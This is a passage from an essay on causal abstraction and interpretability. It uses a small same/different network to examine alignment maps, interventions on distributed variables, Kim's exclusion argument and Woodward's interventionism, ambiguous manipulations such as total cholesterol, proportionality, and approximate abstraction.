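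A different rule, "a sum of 0 means same", would classify this case correctly, and it agrees with the original rule on every natural input. But no rule can correctly classify the case where h1 is 200 and h2 is 0. This state corresponds to neither value of B1, because the network answers "no" whether or not the second pair matches. If B1 were "same", the network should answer "yes" when the second pair matches, and if B1 were "different", it should answer "yes" when the second pair doesn't match.

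Beckers and Halpern required π to cover every pattern that a group can take. By that standard, B1 can't be aligned with h1 and h2 if the units can take any value. Geiger and colleagues relax the requirement by leaving π undefined for patterns that no input produces. The abstraction then covers only interventions that give the units values they also have on some input, which are the interchange interventions researchers use in practice. A claim that a network implements an algorithm may therefore be true over a much narrower range of interventions than it seems to be.

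### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the two-pair task could not find separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2. The researchers could separate the two only after rotating the space of activations, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of many neurons.

Another example from *Causal Abstraction* shows why this helps. A network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between are two neurons, whose values come from rotating (a, b) by 20 degrees:

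- n1 = 0.94a + 0.34b
- n2 = −0.34a + 0.94b

Each neuron holds a mixture of a and b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the neurons are at 0.34 and 0.94. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the network would have output if a had been 1, and copies in the value of n1 from a run in which both inputs were 1. The neurons are then at 1.28 and 0.94. Rotating back gives 0.88 for a and 1.32 for b, which are values the variables never take, and the network outputs 0. Changing only a requires changing both neurons, to 1.28 and 0.60, and the network then outputs 1.

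Rotation is a bijective translation, so each old state corresponds to exactly one new state and vice versa, and no information is lost. The intervention on a adds 0.94 to n1 and subtracts 0.34 from n2 rather than fixing each neuron at a constant, so the neurons' final values depend on what the network computed for b. Earlier versions of the theory mostly dealt with interventions that replace a variable's rule outright. Geiger and colleagues extended it to operations that modify the existing rule, which they call interventionals, as long as these can be combined the way ordinary interventions can.

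With interventionals available, every bijective translation satisfies the equation automatically, so translating a network doesn't test anything. The test comes when someone groups the new variables, merges their values and checks whether the simpler model still gives the right predictions. Geiger and colleagues combine the two steps in a definition of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the network has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. Which translations to permit is a large question, because sufficiently complicated ones can match networks to algorithms that they don't seem to use.

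### Where constitution enters, and where causation does

In this formalism, only the alignment map expresses the claim that h1 and h2 make up B1. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the theory in category theory, the mathematics of structure and composition, and splits the claim into two maps. One lists the low-level variables that belong to each high-level variable, as in "B1 consists of h1 and h2". The other translates values, as in "0 and 0 count as same". Neither map describes one thing causing another.

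A researcher chooses which group of neurons to align with each variable in the algorithm, instead of discovering the alignment by intervention. Geiger and colleagues write in *Causal Abstraction* that the hidden neurons get their high-level meaning "by stipulation". Once the researcher has chosen the groups, filling in the values is mechanical. The researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same input, then assigns B1's value in the algorithm to the state of B1's group in the network.

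Some choices fail at this stage. Suppose a researcher assigns B1 to h1 alone. The value of h1 is 0 both for two diamonds, where B1 is "same", and for a circle followed by a diamond, where B1 is "different". A map can't assign two values of B1 to the same state of h1, so no map exists. In philosophical terms, B1 doesn't supervene on h1. The researcher can propose any group, but B1 must at least supervene on it over the network's normal inputs.

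Other choices give a map that works on natural inputs but fails under intervention. In the small network, k3 is 0 whenever the first pair matches and 1 whenever it doesn't, so reading B1 from k3 gives the right value on every natural input. But if both pairs match and a researcher sets k3 to 1, the sum before the last ReLU falls from 0 to −0.99 and the answer stays "yes". The high-level model predicts "no", since B1 is now "different" and B2 is still "same". Changing k3 doesn't have the effects that changing B1 should have, because k1 and k2 also carry information about the first pair.

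The causal claim is in the equation, which compares the results of interventions at the two levels. B1 can be read off from k3 at least as well as from h1 and h2, and only running the network under an intervention shows the difference between the two maps. So the claim that these activations make up B1 is a stipulation, subject to supervenience, while the claim that B1 causes the answer is a prediction that experiments can refute.

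Passing the test doesn't confirm the stipulation, though Mossé and colleagues come close to suggesting that it does. They expect an alignment that follows a real constitutive relation to satisfy the equation, at least largely, and they take a serious failure as a sign that the alignment is wrong. But total cholesterol does consist of LDL and HDL, and the equation still fails because the two have opposite effects. Failure can mean that the whole is a poor variable for predicting this particular effect, even if the account of its parts is correct.

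The equation can also hold where there is no constitution. A heatstroke model in Fahrenheit is an exact transformation of the one in Celsius, and vice versa, but neither scale makes up the other. Philosophers usually hold that constitution runs in only one direction, with parts making up a whole.

The formalism has no symbol for constitution. Mossé and colleagues say that an alignment can equally represent constitution, a logical relation or the relation of a colour to its shades, and that strictly speaking any model can be aligned with any other. The constraints of Beckers and colleagues mark some relations as non-causal, but do not distinguish unit conversions, changes of coordinates and part-whole relations from one another.

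An alignment can even come from a causal graph. Saulus and colleagues start with a graph in which causal arrows run from low-level variables to a high-level factor, and from the factor to other low-level variables. They then collapse the graph once onto the low-level variables and once onto the factors, and prove that the factor model satisfies the strict version of exact transformation that Beckers and Halpern proposed. The arrows into the factor become part of the map between the two models. If the factor is only a summary of the low-level variables, a philosopher would call this relation constitution, but we can't tell from the final pair of models whether it was constitution or causation.

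*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for a map to give two low-level states the same high-level value. The states may have the same effects on later variables, or earlier variables may affect them in the same way. In the small network, these reasons lead to different groupings. The patterns 1, 0 and 0, 1 have the same effects, which is why both can count as "different". But a diamond followed by a circle always produces 1, 0, and a circle followed by a diamond always produces 0, 1, so grouping states by their causes would keep the two patterns apart. The distinction gives a principled reason to prefer one map to another, but it doesn't explain why states grouped by their causes or effects should make up a variable.

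The reasons for calling a map constitutive have to come from outside the formalism. For race, they come from social theory, where people disagree. On "thin" views, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, while on "thick" views it also depends on social facts. The two views lead to different alignments for the same résumé experiment. Mossé and colleagues value the formalism for making such assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them.

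The case of B1 is easier, since h1 and h2 determine its value by definition. But a sceptic could object that B1 is only a convenient name for certain states of h1 and h2, because its defining equation would still hold if that were true.

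## The exclusion argument: whether the activations leave the high-level variable anything to cause

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim aimed the exclusion argument at non-reductive physicalism. This is the view that mental states depend entirely on brain states, are not identical to them, and still have physical effects. Kim argued that nobody can consistently hold all of this. The argument carries over to B1, the variable that records whether the first two items match, and the activations that realise it:

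1. **Distinctness.** B1 is not the same thing as its activations.
2. **Supervenience.** B1 can't change unless those activations change.
3. **Sufficiency.** The activations in B1's layer, taken together, are enough to bring about the output.
4. **No systematic overdetermination.** Outputs don't regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
5. **Conclusion.** B1 does not cause the output.

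For a network, the third premise follows from arithmetic, although philosophers dispute whether every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. In the small network for the two-pair task, h1 to h4 determine the output y, so someone who knew all four values could not predict y any better by also learning B1.

The fourth premise is about cases where, for example, neuron A sets off neurons B and C, either of which would be enough to make neuron D fire. It makes sense to count B and C as two causes because each has its own route to D, but B1 has no route of its own. In a passage that Baumgartner quotes in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), Kim complains that a high-level cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and asks why supervenience should entitle it to do so.

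Weslake (2024) points out in *Exclusion Excluded* that the argument needs an exception for causal chains. The activations in layer 11 may be sufficient for the output, but the activations in layer 10 still cause it by way of layer 11. The exception doesn't cover B1, because B1 comes neither before nor after its own activations in the chain.

Weslake notes that if exclusion is a problem for mental states, it is a problem for every variable outside the most complete physical description. That includes activations, which are numbers that a chip stores as electrical states. Those states are enough to produce the electrical states that encode the output. So a sceptic can't use the exclusion argument to show that activations are causes and B1 isn't, unless activations are related to the chip in a way that B1 isn't related to activations.

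### A version with weaker premises

Many philosophers have tried to answer the exclusion argument by rejecting its fourth premise, and interventionism seems to help them. An experimenter can keep neuron C silent and show that whether D fires depends on B, then keep B silent and show that whether D fires depends on C. Both therefore count as causes of D, even though either alone would have been enough. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that interventionism protects high-level causes from exclusion and also provides a way to discover their effects.

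Baumgartner replied that Woodward's definitions produce an exclusion argument of their own. For B1, it goes as follows:

1. B1 causes the output only if some possible intervention on B1 would change the output.
2. An intervention on B1 must be independent of every cause of the output that acts by a route avoiding B1.
3. The activations cause the output. They neither cause B1 nor are caused by it, so their route avoids B1.
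4. An intervention on B1 would therefore have to change B1 and leave its activations as they were.
5. Supervenience makes this impossible, so B1 does not cause the output.

These steps require only that the activations have some influence on the output. The activations need not be sufficient for it, and the steps don't rule out overdetermination. Neurons B and C both count as causes of D because an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. An experimenter can't do this with B1 and its activations, because every intervention on B1 is fat-handed, meaning that it also changes the activations.

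Leaving the activations out of the causal model doesn't help either. Woodward's original definition makes causation, but not intervention, relative to a chosen set of variables. An intervention on B1 must be independent of all the output's other causes, including any left out of the causal model.

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010), Baumgartner agrees with Shapiro and Sober that science should settle which high-level variables have effects, and takes the argument as evidence that a premise is wrong rather than accepting its conclusion. The faulty premise could be Woodward's definition of intervention or the claim that high-level variables are distinct from what realises them.

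### What an experimenter should hold fixed

Shapiro and Sober had already objected that the required test is both impossible and irrelevant. Experimenters hold things fixed to rule out confounders, which are other possible causes of the result. To find out whether a drug cures a disease, they control for the patients' age and diet, but they don't try to change the drug while keeping the pill's chemical composition the same.

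Woodward's first response, in 2008, was to treat a causal claim as ill-defined if the interventions it refers to are impossible. As Baumgartner remarks, this blocks the exclusion argument but makes "B1 causes the output" meaningless, when its defenders wanted it to be true. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, instead argues that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner reconstructs the amended definitions in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013). There are two changes:

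- An intervention on X with respect to Y may reach Y through X or through a variable that X supervenes on. It must still be independent of Y's remaining causes.
- An experimenter who tests whether X causes Y must hold other variables fixed, but not the ones that X or Y supervenes on.

Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that intervening on a high-level variable changes its realiser at the same time, to fit the variable's new value.

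Under the amended definitions, B1 can be a cause. Changing h1 and h2 in the small network from a "same" pattern to a "different" one now counts as an intervention on B1, and it changes the answer.

A variable can still supervene on h1 and h2 without causing the answer. One example is the position of the diamond when the first pair doesn't match. The pattern is 1, 0 if the diamond is the first item and 0, 1 if it is the second. Swapping one pattern for the other changes the diamond's position but never changes the answer, so the position doesn't cause the answer, even though the activations it supervenes on do.

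### Whether the evidence supports the extra arrow

Baumgartner objects that the amended definitions settle the question without evidence. Two causal diagrams of the network could both show the activations in B1's layer affecting the next layer. The first also has an arrow from B1 to the next layer, while in the second B1 is a by-product with no effects. The diagrams predict different results only for an experiment that changes B1 while holding its activations fixed. Nobody can do that, so no experiment can tell the diagrams apart.

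Even so, the amended definitions always favour the first diagram. Baumgartner considers two ways to understand this preference. It might be a claim about the world, that a variable like B1 is never a mere by-product when changing it goes along with a change in the next layer, but that is what defenders of high-level causes were supposed to show. Or it might be a harmless convention for drawing diagrams, but then people could just as well choose to draw as few arrows as possible.

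Woodward's answer is close to the second reading. Interventionists hold that every causal difference is a difference in what someone could bring about by manipulating things. The two diagrams don't differ in this way, so they describe the same causal structure, and it makes no sense to ask which is true.

For a network this seems right, and interpretability researchers lose very little by accepting it. They need to know whether changing B1's activations from a "same" pattern to a "different" pattern changes the output, and they can test this by experiment even if B1 has no effect beyond that of its activations. Such a change sometimes has no effect on the output, as the example of the diamond's position shows.

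The amended definitions make B1 less independent than some philosophers want the mind to be. If researchers read B1 from layer 10 and hold everything in layer 11 fixed, changing B1 no longer affects the output. B1 directly affects nothing beyond layer 11, and from there on its influence is the same as that of its activations.

### The argument in causal Bayes nets

In 2017, Alexander Gebharter used causal Bayes nets to reach the same conclusion as the exclusion argument. A causal Bayes net is a diagram of causal arrows between variables, together with the variables' probabilities. Two conditions connect the arrows to the probabilities. Under the Markov condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. Under the minimality condition, removing any arrow would violate the Markov condition.

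Gebharter extended both rules to diagrams that contain supervenience as well as causation. As Stern and Eva (2020) reconstruct the argument in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, the activations have one arrow to the output, for causation, and another to B1, for supervenience. The activations settle the value of B1 with probability 1. Once someone knows them, B1 can't provide any further information:

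P(output | activations, B1) = P(output | activations).

An arrow from B1 to the output would therefore be superfluous, which would violate minimality. Like Baumgartner's version, this argument works even if the activations aren't sufficient for the output.

Stern and Eva accept the calculation but deny that a missing arrow in one diagram proves there is no causation. Their example is a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancel out, a diagram with only the pill and thrombosis has no arrow between them, even though the pill causes thrombosis. They conclude that X can cause Y as long as an arrow or chain of arrows leads from X to Y in at least one suitable diagram. A diagram that leaves out the activations needs an arrow from B1 to the output, because the two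 are correlated.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the arrow in the thrombosis case appears when someone adds a variable to the diagram, while the arrow in the case of B1 appears when someone removes one. Removing a variable can also create false arrows. For example, sales of ice cream and suntan lotion rise and fall together because both depend on the weather, so in a diagram without the weather, one would seem to cause the other.

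So the reply depends on whether the diagram may leave out the activations. The usual rule is that a diagram must include every common cause of its variables, which is why it must include the weather. The activations cause the output, but they don't cause B1, so they are not a common cause and the rule allows the diagram to omit them. A defender of exclusion could propose a stricter rule, under which a diagram must also include anything that one of its variables supervenes on and another depends on. B1 would then have no effects. Stern and Eva admit that they can't refute someone who adopts the stricter rule for independent reasons. They show only that nothing in the theory of Bayes nets requires it. They also describe an intermediate rule, under which the diagram must include the activations only if they carry information about the output that B1 lacks.

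### Whether B1 is distinct from its activations

For B1, distinctness is the easiest premise to reject. B1's definition is a formula over h1 and h2, so one could say that B1 is just a fact about them. Baumgartner grants that this kind of reduction would block the interventionist argument. If B1 isn't distinct from its activations, the two don't have separate routes to the output, and it no longer matters that nobody can change one without the other.

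Kim favoured a similar solution for part of the mind. He wanted to define a mental state by its causal role, and then identify each instance of it with whatever physical state plays that role on that occasion. He thought this would fail for conscious feelings such as pain, and concluded that those feelings have no effects. B1 does not have this problem, because a formula defines it completely.

Baumgartner makes a related point about Woodward's analogy with total cholesterol. The total is just LDL plus HDL, so saying that it affects the heart is a less detailed description of the same bodily process as saying that LDL and HDL do. A test of the total's effect therefore doesn't need to hold LDL and HDL fixed. Baumgartner objects that this doesn't help people who think mental states are something more than brain states. But B1, like total cholesterol, is nothing more than its components, so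 for networks the objection supports Woodward.

B1 can't be identical to the pair of activations, however, since the pair has three patterns on natural inputs and B1 has only two values. There are two ways around this:

- **Instance by instance.** On a given occasion, B1's being "different" is the same event as the pair's being at 1, 0. On another occasion it is the same event as the pair's being at 0, 1.
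- **As a coarser property.** B1's being "different" is the property of being at 1, 0 or at 0, 1. It relates to the two patterns much as red relates to scarlet and crimson. On the analysis that Baumgartner adopts, red is nothing over and above its shades, and its effects are the effects of whichever shade is present.

Either way, the output has only one cause, rather than the two counted in the exclusion argument, so B1 has no causal powers that its activations lack. Some non-reductive physicalists can't accept this conclusion for mental states, because they insist that mental states have causal powers that their physical bases lack. But nobody who studies B1 or Schiffman's grammatical-number axis needs to claim such additional powers for it.

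The identity of B1 with its activations shows that they are not competing causes, but it doesn't show that B1 has any effect. For example, the position of the diamond is also nothing more than h1 and h2, yet it makes no difference to the answer.

The identity reply also covers only variables defined entirely in terms of activations. Weslake gives the example of a pocket calculator, where the meaning of a state depends on both the calculator's physical condition and how people interpret it. The calculator would display the same digits however people interpreted them. Yet the interventionist test seems to count the meaning as a cause of the output, because if the interpretation stays the same, changing the meaning requires changing the physical condition, which may change the output.

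A variable with an idle component can still be a cause. For example, only the oxygen in air matters for lighting a match, yet air counts as a cause of the flame. Weslake finds the same causal structure in the air and calculator cases, and concludes that interventionists still need to explain why air is a cause and the calculator's meanings are not. The same difficulty arises if "the model represents the subject as plural" is partly a claim about how the activations relate to language outside the network. It may therefore affect the axis when treated as a representation of grammatical number, though not when the axis is defined only as a formula over activations.

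### One model or two

Causal abstraction keeps B1 and its activations in separate models, so they never appear as rival causes in one diagram. On its own, this only sidesteps the exclusion argument. Woodward's original definition takes account of all causes, including those that a model leaves out. Otherwise, someone could make barometer readings count as a cause of storms by leaving out air pressure and choosing an "intervention" on the reading that also tracks the pressure.

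Gebharter and Sekatskaya have constructed an exclusion argument that works even if B1 and its activations never share a model. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024), they allow only models whose variables people could set independently of one another. For B1, their reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose B1 causes the output in some permitted model. Replacing B1 with its activations gives another permitted model, in which the activations cause the output.
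2. Any intervention on B1 must cause B1 in some permitted model. Replacing B1 with its activations in that model shows that the intervention also causes the activations.
3. The intervention therefore reaches the output by two routes, one through B1 and the other through the activations. By the original definition it is not an intervention on B1 at all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya respond by weakening supervenience, so that a physical state makes some mental states likelier than others without necessarily determining which one occurs. In their example, a physical variable has four values, at which the probability of a mental state is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. At any of the first three values, the mental state could appear or disappear while the physical variable stayed the same, so one could intervene on the mental state alone. But if such a change had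 physical effects, physical causes would no longer be enough to explain everything physical. They suggest either accepting this or saying that mental states affect only other mental states.

This solution isn't available for B1, because the formula makes B1 "same" with probability 1 when h1 and h2 are both 0. Looking at h1 alone does leave B1 uncertain: if all four combinations of items in the first pair are equally common, B1 is "same" in two thirds of the cases where h1 is 0. But checking h2 as well removes this uncertainty.

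Weslake's solution is better, and it changes the definition of intervention less than Woodward's does. It has two rules. First, no causal model may contain both a variable and the variables that necessitate its value. Second, a route that avoids X disqualifies an intervention on X only if some permitted model contains that route along with the intervention, X and the effect. Air pressure can appear in a model with the barometer and the storm, so it still disqualifies the fake intervention on the reading. The activations can't appear in a model with B1, so they don't disqualify interventions on B1. This also blocks Gebharter and Sekatskaya's third step, because the route through the activations exists only in models that leave B1 out.

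Weslake's reason for the rule is that a variable can be a confounder only if it could have varied independently. Sober had argued similarly in terms of probabilities. Finding out whether B1 matters when h1 and h2 are both 0 requires comparing the probability of "yes" given that B1 is "same" with its probability given that B1 is "different". But B1 can't be "different" when h1 and h2 are both 0, so the second probability is undefined and the comparison can't be made.

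Causal abstraction also requires the two models to agree under interventions. Suppose a low-level model contains air pressure, the barometer and the storm, while in a high-level model the barometer reading causes the storm. The high-level model is right as long as nobody interferes. But if someone pushes the needle up on a day of low pressure, the high-level model fails because it predicts no storm while the low-level model predicts one. A high-level model therefore cannot pass the test by leaving out a real confounder. When researchers set h1 and h2 in the small network, they leave the inputs and the activations for the second pair unchanged, so these cannot have caused the change in the answer.

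Using two models together with this check therefore answers the confounding part of the exclusion argument. A sceptic can still say that only the low-level model describes real causes. No experiment will refute this, but the sceptic must then explain why activations count as real causes when they supervene on the electrical states of a chip. If they count because they are nothing over and above those electrical states, then B1 counts too, because it is nothing over and above the activations.

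A single model can also include both levels if it treats their relation as a constraint, as Beckers and colleagues do for cholesterol. For the small network, the constraint would be that B1 is "same" exactly when h1 equals h2. Baumgartner's argument requires a test in which B1 becomes "different" while h1 and h2 stay at 0. That test contradicts the constraint, so it can't count as evidence that B1 has no effect.

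Setting B1 to "different" is an ambiguous intervention in this model, because the constraint allows (h1, h2) to be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Unlike the ambiguity in total cholesterol, this one is harmless, since both patterns lead to the same answer.

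## When a high-level variable has a definite effect

The ambiguity in setting total cholesterol is more serious, as Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show with invented numbers. In their example the protective HDL and the harmful LDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. They give two versions of the risk of heart disease:

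| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. In version 1, the patient's risk of heart disease becomes 10% if the doctor does this with high HDL and 80% if the doctor does it with high LDL. The figures imply that about 48% of the population has heart disease, so setting the total to medium could greatly lower the patient's risk or greatly raise it.

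A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give a single number that depended on how the drug worked. If the drug produced high HDL in half the patients and high LDL in the other half, their average risk would be 45%, and total cholesterol would seem to have almost no effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be more honest to report the whole range of effects, or to say "can't tell".

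Whether a variable has a definite effect depends on the outcome. In version 2, a medium total gives a 30% risk of heart disease whether HDL is low or high, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease in the example is indefinite. That disease depends only on HDL, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, so setting the total to medium could produce either risk.

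The same problem arises for any quantity that adds up components with different effects, such as years of education or calories eaten. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the effect for linear models. Let the total be A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and let βⱼ be the effect of one unit of component j on the outcome. If an intervention that raises A by one unit raises component j by dⱼ on average, its effect is

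β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ.

For example, suppose a unit of LDL adds 2 to a risk score and a unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by one unit adds 2 if the unit is all LDL, subtracts 1 if it is all HDL, and adds 0.5 if it is half of each. The change in the score is the same for every mixture only if each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over its components, although people rarely state it.

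Schiffman's grammatical-number axis is also a weighted sum of activations. Many different changes to the activations would move its value from singular to plural by the same amount. An experiment that moves the activations straight along the axis tests only one of these changes, so it doesn't show that the others would have the same effect on the verb.

### Why the realisers of a value must agree

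The equation that defines causal abstraction rules out ambiguous manipulations. Suppose i and j are two permitted low-level interventions, and both translate into the same high-level intervention, "set X to x". Then ω(i) = ω(j), and it follows that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

All permitted realisers of a value must lead to the same high-level result. Version 1 of the cholesterol example fails this test. Version 2 passes if heart disease is the only outcome in the high-level model, but fails if the model also includes the disease that depends on HDL.

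Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reaches almost the same requirement, which he calls conditional irrelevance, by asking when scientists may leave out low-level detail. The high-level variable and the low-level details must both affect the outcome, but changing the details must make no difference as long as the high-level variable keeps the same value. A gas nearly meets this requirement, because its temperature affects its pressure, and at a given temperature it hardly ever matters which molecules are moving where.

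Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than having many realisers. A medium cholesterol level has two realisers in both versions of the example, but the difference between them is irrelevant to heart disease only in version 2.

A high-level model can satisfy the equation by correctly representing X as having no effect. Woodward's condition also excludes this case, because it requires X to make a difference.

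### The same test in the small network

The table shows the rule "equal means same" applied to four patterns of h1 and h2 in the small network for the two-pair task. For each pattern, it gives the sum before the last ReLU. The network outputs "no" when this sum is above 0.

| h1, h2 | B1 | Second pair matches | Second pair doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | different | 0.01, no | −1.98, yes |
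| 0, 1 | different | 0.01, no | −1.98, yes |
| 0, 0 | same | 0, yes | 0.01, no |
| 1, 1 | same | 0.02, no | −1.97, yes |

Once B1 is fixed, it doesn't matter which realiser of "different" is used, because both give the same results, but the two realisers of "same" give opposite answers. For instance, when the second pair matches, setting h1 and h2 to 1 makes k1 and k3 both 2 and leaves k2 and k4 at 0. The sum is then 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

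However, no input produces the pattern 1, 1, because h1 is above 0 only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1. So B1 has a definite effect if the permitted realisers are the three patterns that inputs produce, and an indefinite effect if they also include 1, 1.

Counting 1, 1 as "different" instead would fix this case, but not patterns like 200, 0, which fit neither value of B1. Whether to permit patterns that no input produces depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know why the network answers its inputs as it does can ignore 1, 1, because no input produces it, but it matters for predicting the results of arbitrary tampering. It is also far harder to tell which patterns inputs can produce in a large trained model.

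### Whether the high-level variable is the better cause

If conditional irrelevance holds, people can explain the answer using B1 without losing information about what the answer depends on. Some philosophers go further and argue that the high-level variable is a better cause than its realiser.

The usual example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that pecks at red things, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet chip and pecks. "It pecked because the chip was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the chip was scarlet", since any other red would have worked too. Yablo's name for what the better explanation has is proportionality. In the precise definition that Woodward quotes, a property is proportional to an effect if it passes two tests:

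- **It is not too specific.** If the object had had some more general property without this one, the effect would not have occurred.
- **It is not too general.** If the object had had this property without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have occurred.

"Scarlet" is too specific, because a red chip that wasn't scarlet would also have made the pigeon peck. "Coloured" is too general, because a coloured chip might have been blue. "Red" passes both tests. Similarly, when the second pair matches and the first doesn't, the pattern 1, 0 is too specific to be proportional to the answer "no", because 0, 1 would also have given that answer. B1's being "different" is proportional to that answer.

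List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, use a similar idea against the exclusion argument. They hold that a cause makes a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. Whether a sufficient low-level cause excludes a high-level one then depends on the facts of the case. Sometimes the high-level property is a cause and excludes its low-level realiser from being one.

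That reversal depends on what would have happened without the realiser. Suppose the network sees a diamond and a circle, then two smiling faces. The pattern is 1, 0 and the answer is "no". If the alternative to 1, 0 is 0, 1, the answer would still have been "no", so B1 made a difference and the pattern didn't. If the alternative is 0, 0, the answer would have been "yes", so both made a difference. The alternative 0, 0 seems closer to what actually happened, because it requires changing only one of the two items, while 0, 1 requires changing both. So at least in this case, difference-making gives no reason to deny that the activations are a cause.

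Woodward defends the more modest position that the high-level explanation is no worse than the detailed one. He doesn't think that its truth makes the detailed explanation false. A detailed list of shades, with a rule for which ones make the pigeon peck, contains all the information that "red" does, but often the high-level explanation is the only one that people can write down. This position is enough for interpretability researchers, who want to justify describing a network in terms of B1 and can do so without showing that the activations are inferior causes.

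### Franklin-Hall's objection

The stronger claim also has a problem with its choice of variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that interventionists accept anything with at least two values as a variable. They must therefore accept one whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of this variable goes with a different outcome, as with "red" and "not red". Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality required only this match between values and outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer the variable with the values "red" and "not red".

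Requiring the variable to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck creates another problem. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The best variable would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. Franklin-Hall calls this "explanatory hypoxia". Also preferring causal relations that hold in many background conditions doesn't help, because someone can write the necessary conditions into the variable itself. She concludes that interventionists need some independent limit on which variables are acceptable.

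The small network has both kinds of bad variable. One has the values 1, 0 and 0, 0, and it matches the answers as well as B1 does when the second pair stays fixed. The variable "exactly one pair matches" is at the other extreme. It covers every input, and all its natural realisers lead to the same answer, but it only restates the task. Any network that answers correctly has a variable like this, because the complete state of a layer through which all the information passes determines the answer.

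McDonald replies in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that interventionists already rely on two limits on variables. A variable's values must be exhaustive, meaning the object always has at least one of them, and exclusive, meaning it never has more than one. Both limits are relative to the possibilities under discussion. "Scarlet or cyan" is normally not exhaustive, because the chip could have been beige. But near a paint factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, it is exhaustive, and the chip's being scarlet is a proportional cause of the pecking.

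Exclusivity also counts against combining separate causes into one variable. Someone can tickle a pigeon while showing it a red target, so tickling and colour belong in separate variables. Woodward adds that combining them loses information. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to the red target but not to the tickling, and a single combined variable can't represent this difference. Blanchard (2020) argues in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that an explanation should identify the interventions that would have changed the outcome. It has to be specific enough to show which factor someone could have changed, and general enough to cover the full pattern of the outcome's dependence on that factor.

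These replies deal with the bad variables in the network. The variable with the values (1, 0) and (0, 0) isn't exhaustive, because a circle followed by a diamond produces (0, 1). "Exactly one pair matches" combines B1 and B2, which a researcher can set separately. A model that keeps B1 and B2 separate correctly predicts what happens when only one of them changes, while the combined variable doesn't distinguish a change in B1 from a change in B2.

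But the network counterpart of McDonald's paint factory raises a problem. Suppose a researcher tests the network only on pairs in which the diamond comes first whenever the first two items differ. The pattern 0, 1 never occurs, so 1, 0 and 0, 0 are exhaustive after all. The researcher then cannot tell whether the network responds to a difference between the items or specifically to a diamond followed by a circle. So which cause is proportional depends on the set of inputs as well as on the network. Franklin-Hall could fairly say that this moves the problem from choosing variables to choosing possibilities. For a network, researchers can at least make the second choice more openly, because they can state which inputs they mean.

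### When the equation holds only mostly

High-level models of real systems are rarely exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of a climate model that summarises thousands of wind and sea-temperature measurements in two variables and predicts the outcome only roughly. To measure how far such a model is from an exact abstraction, they follow the two routes in the equation to a high-level state for each permitted low-level intervention under each background condition. The distance between the two states is the error for that case, and the model's overall error is the largest of these distances. If the overall error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

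The modeller has to choose how to measure distance, so two people who care about different outcomes may disagree about whether a high-level model is good.

Judging a model by its worst case can be too harsh. Someone setting a room to 70°F can ignore the possibility that one corner is scorching and the rest is frozen, averaging 70°F, because a heater with a fan almost never produces that state. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each realiser's error by how likely the intervention is to produce that realiser.

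These two measures can give very different results for B1. The error is 1 if the network and the high-level model give different answers, and 0 if they agree. If the rule is "equal means same" and the pattern 1, 1 is permitted, the worst-case error is 1, because 1, 1 gives the wrong answer whatever the second pair is. If a method for setting B1 to "same" produces 1, 1 with probability p and 0, 0 otherwise, its average error is p. That is 0.5 if the method picks between the two patterns at random, 0.01 if it produces 1, 1 once in a hundred times, and 0 if it uses only natural patterns. The average error therefore depends on how B1 is set, even when the network and B1 stay the same.

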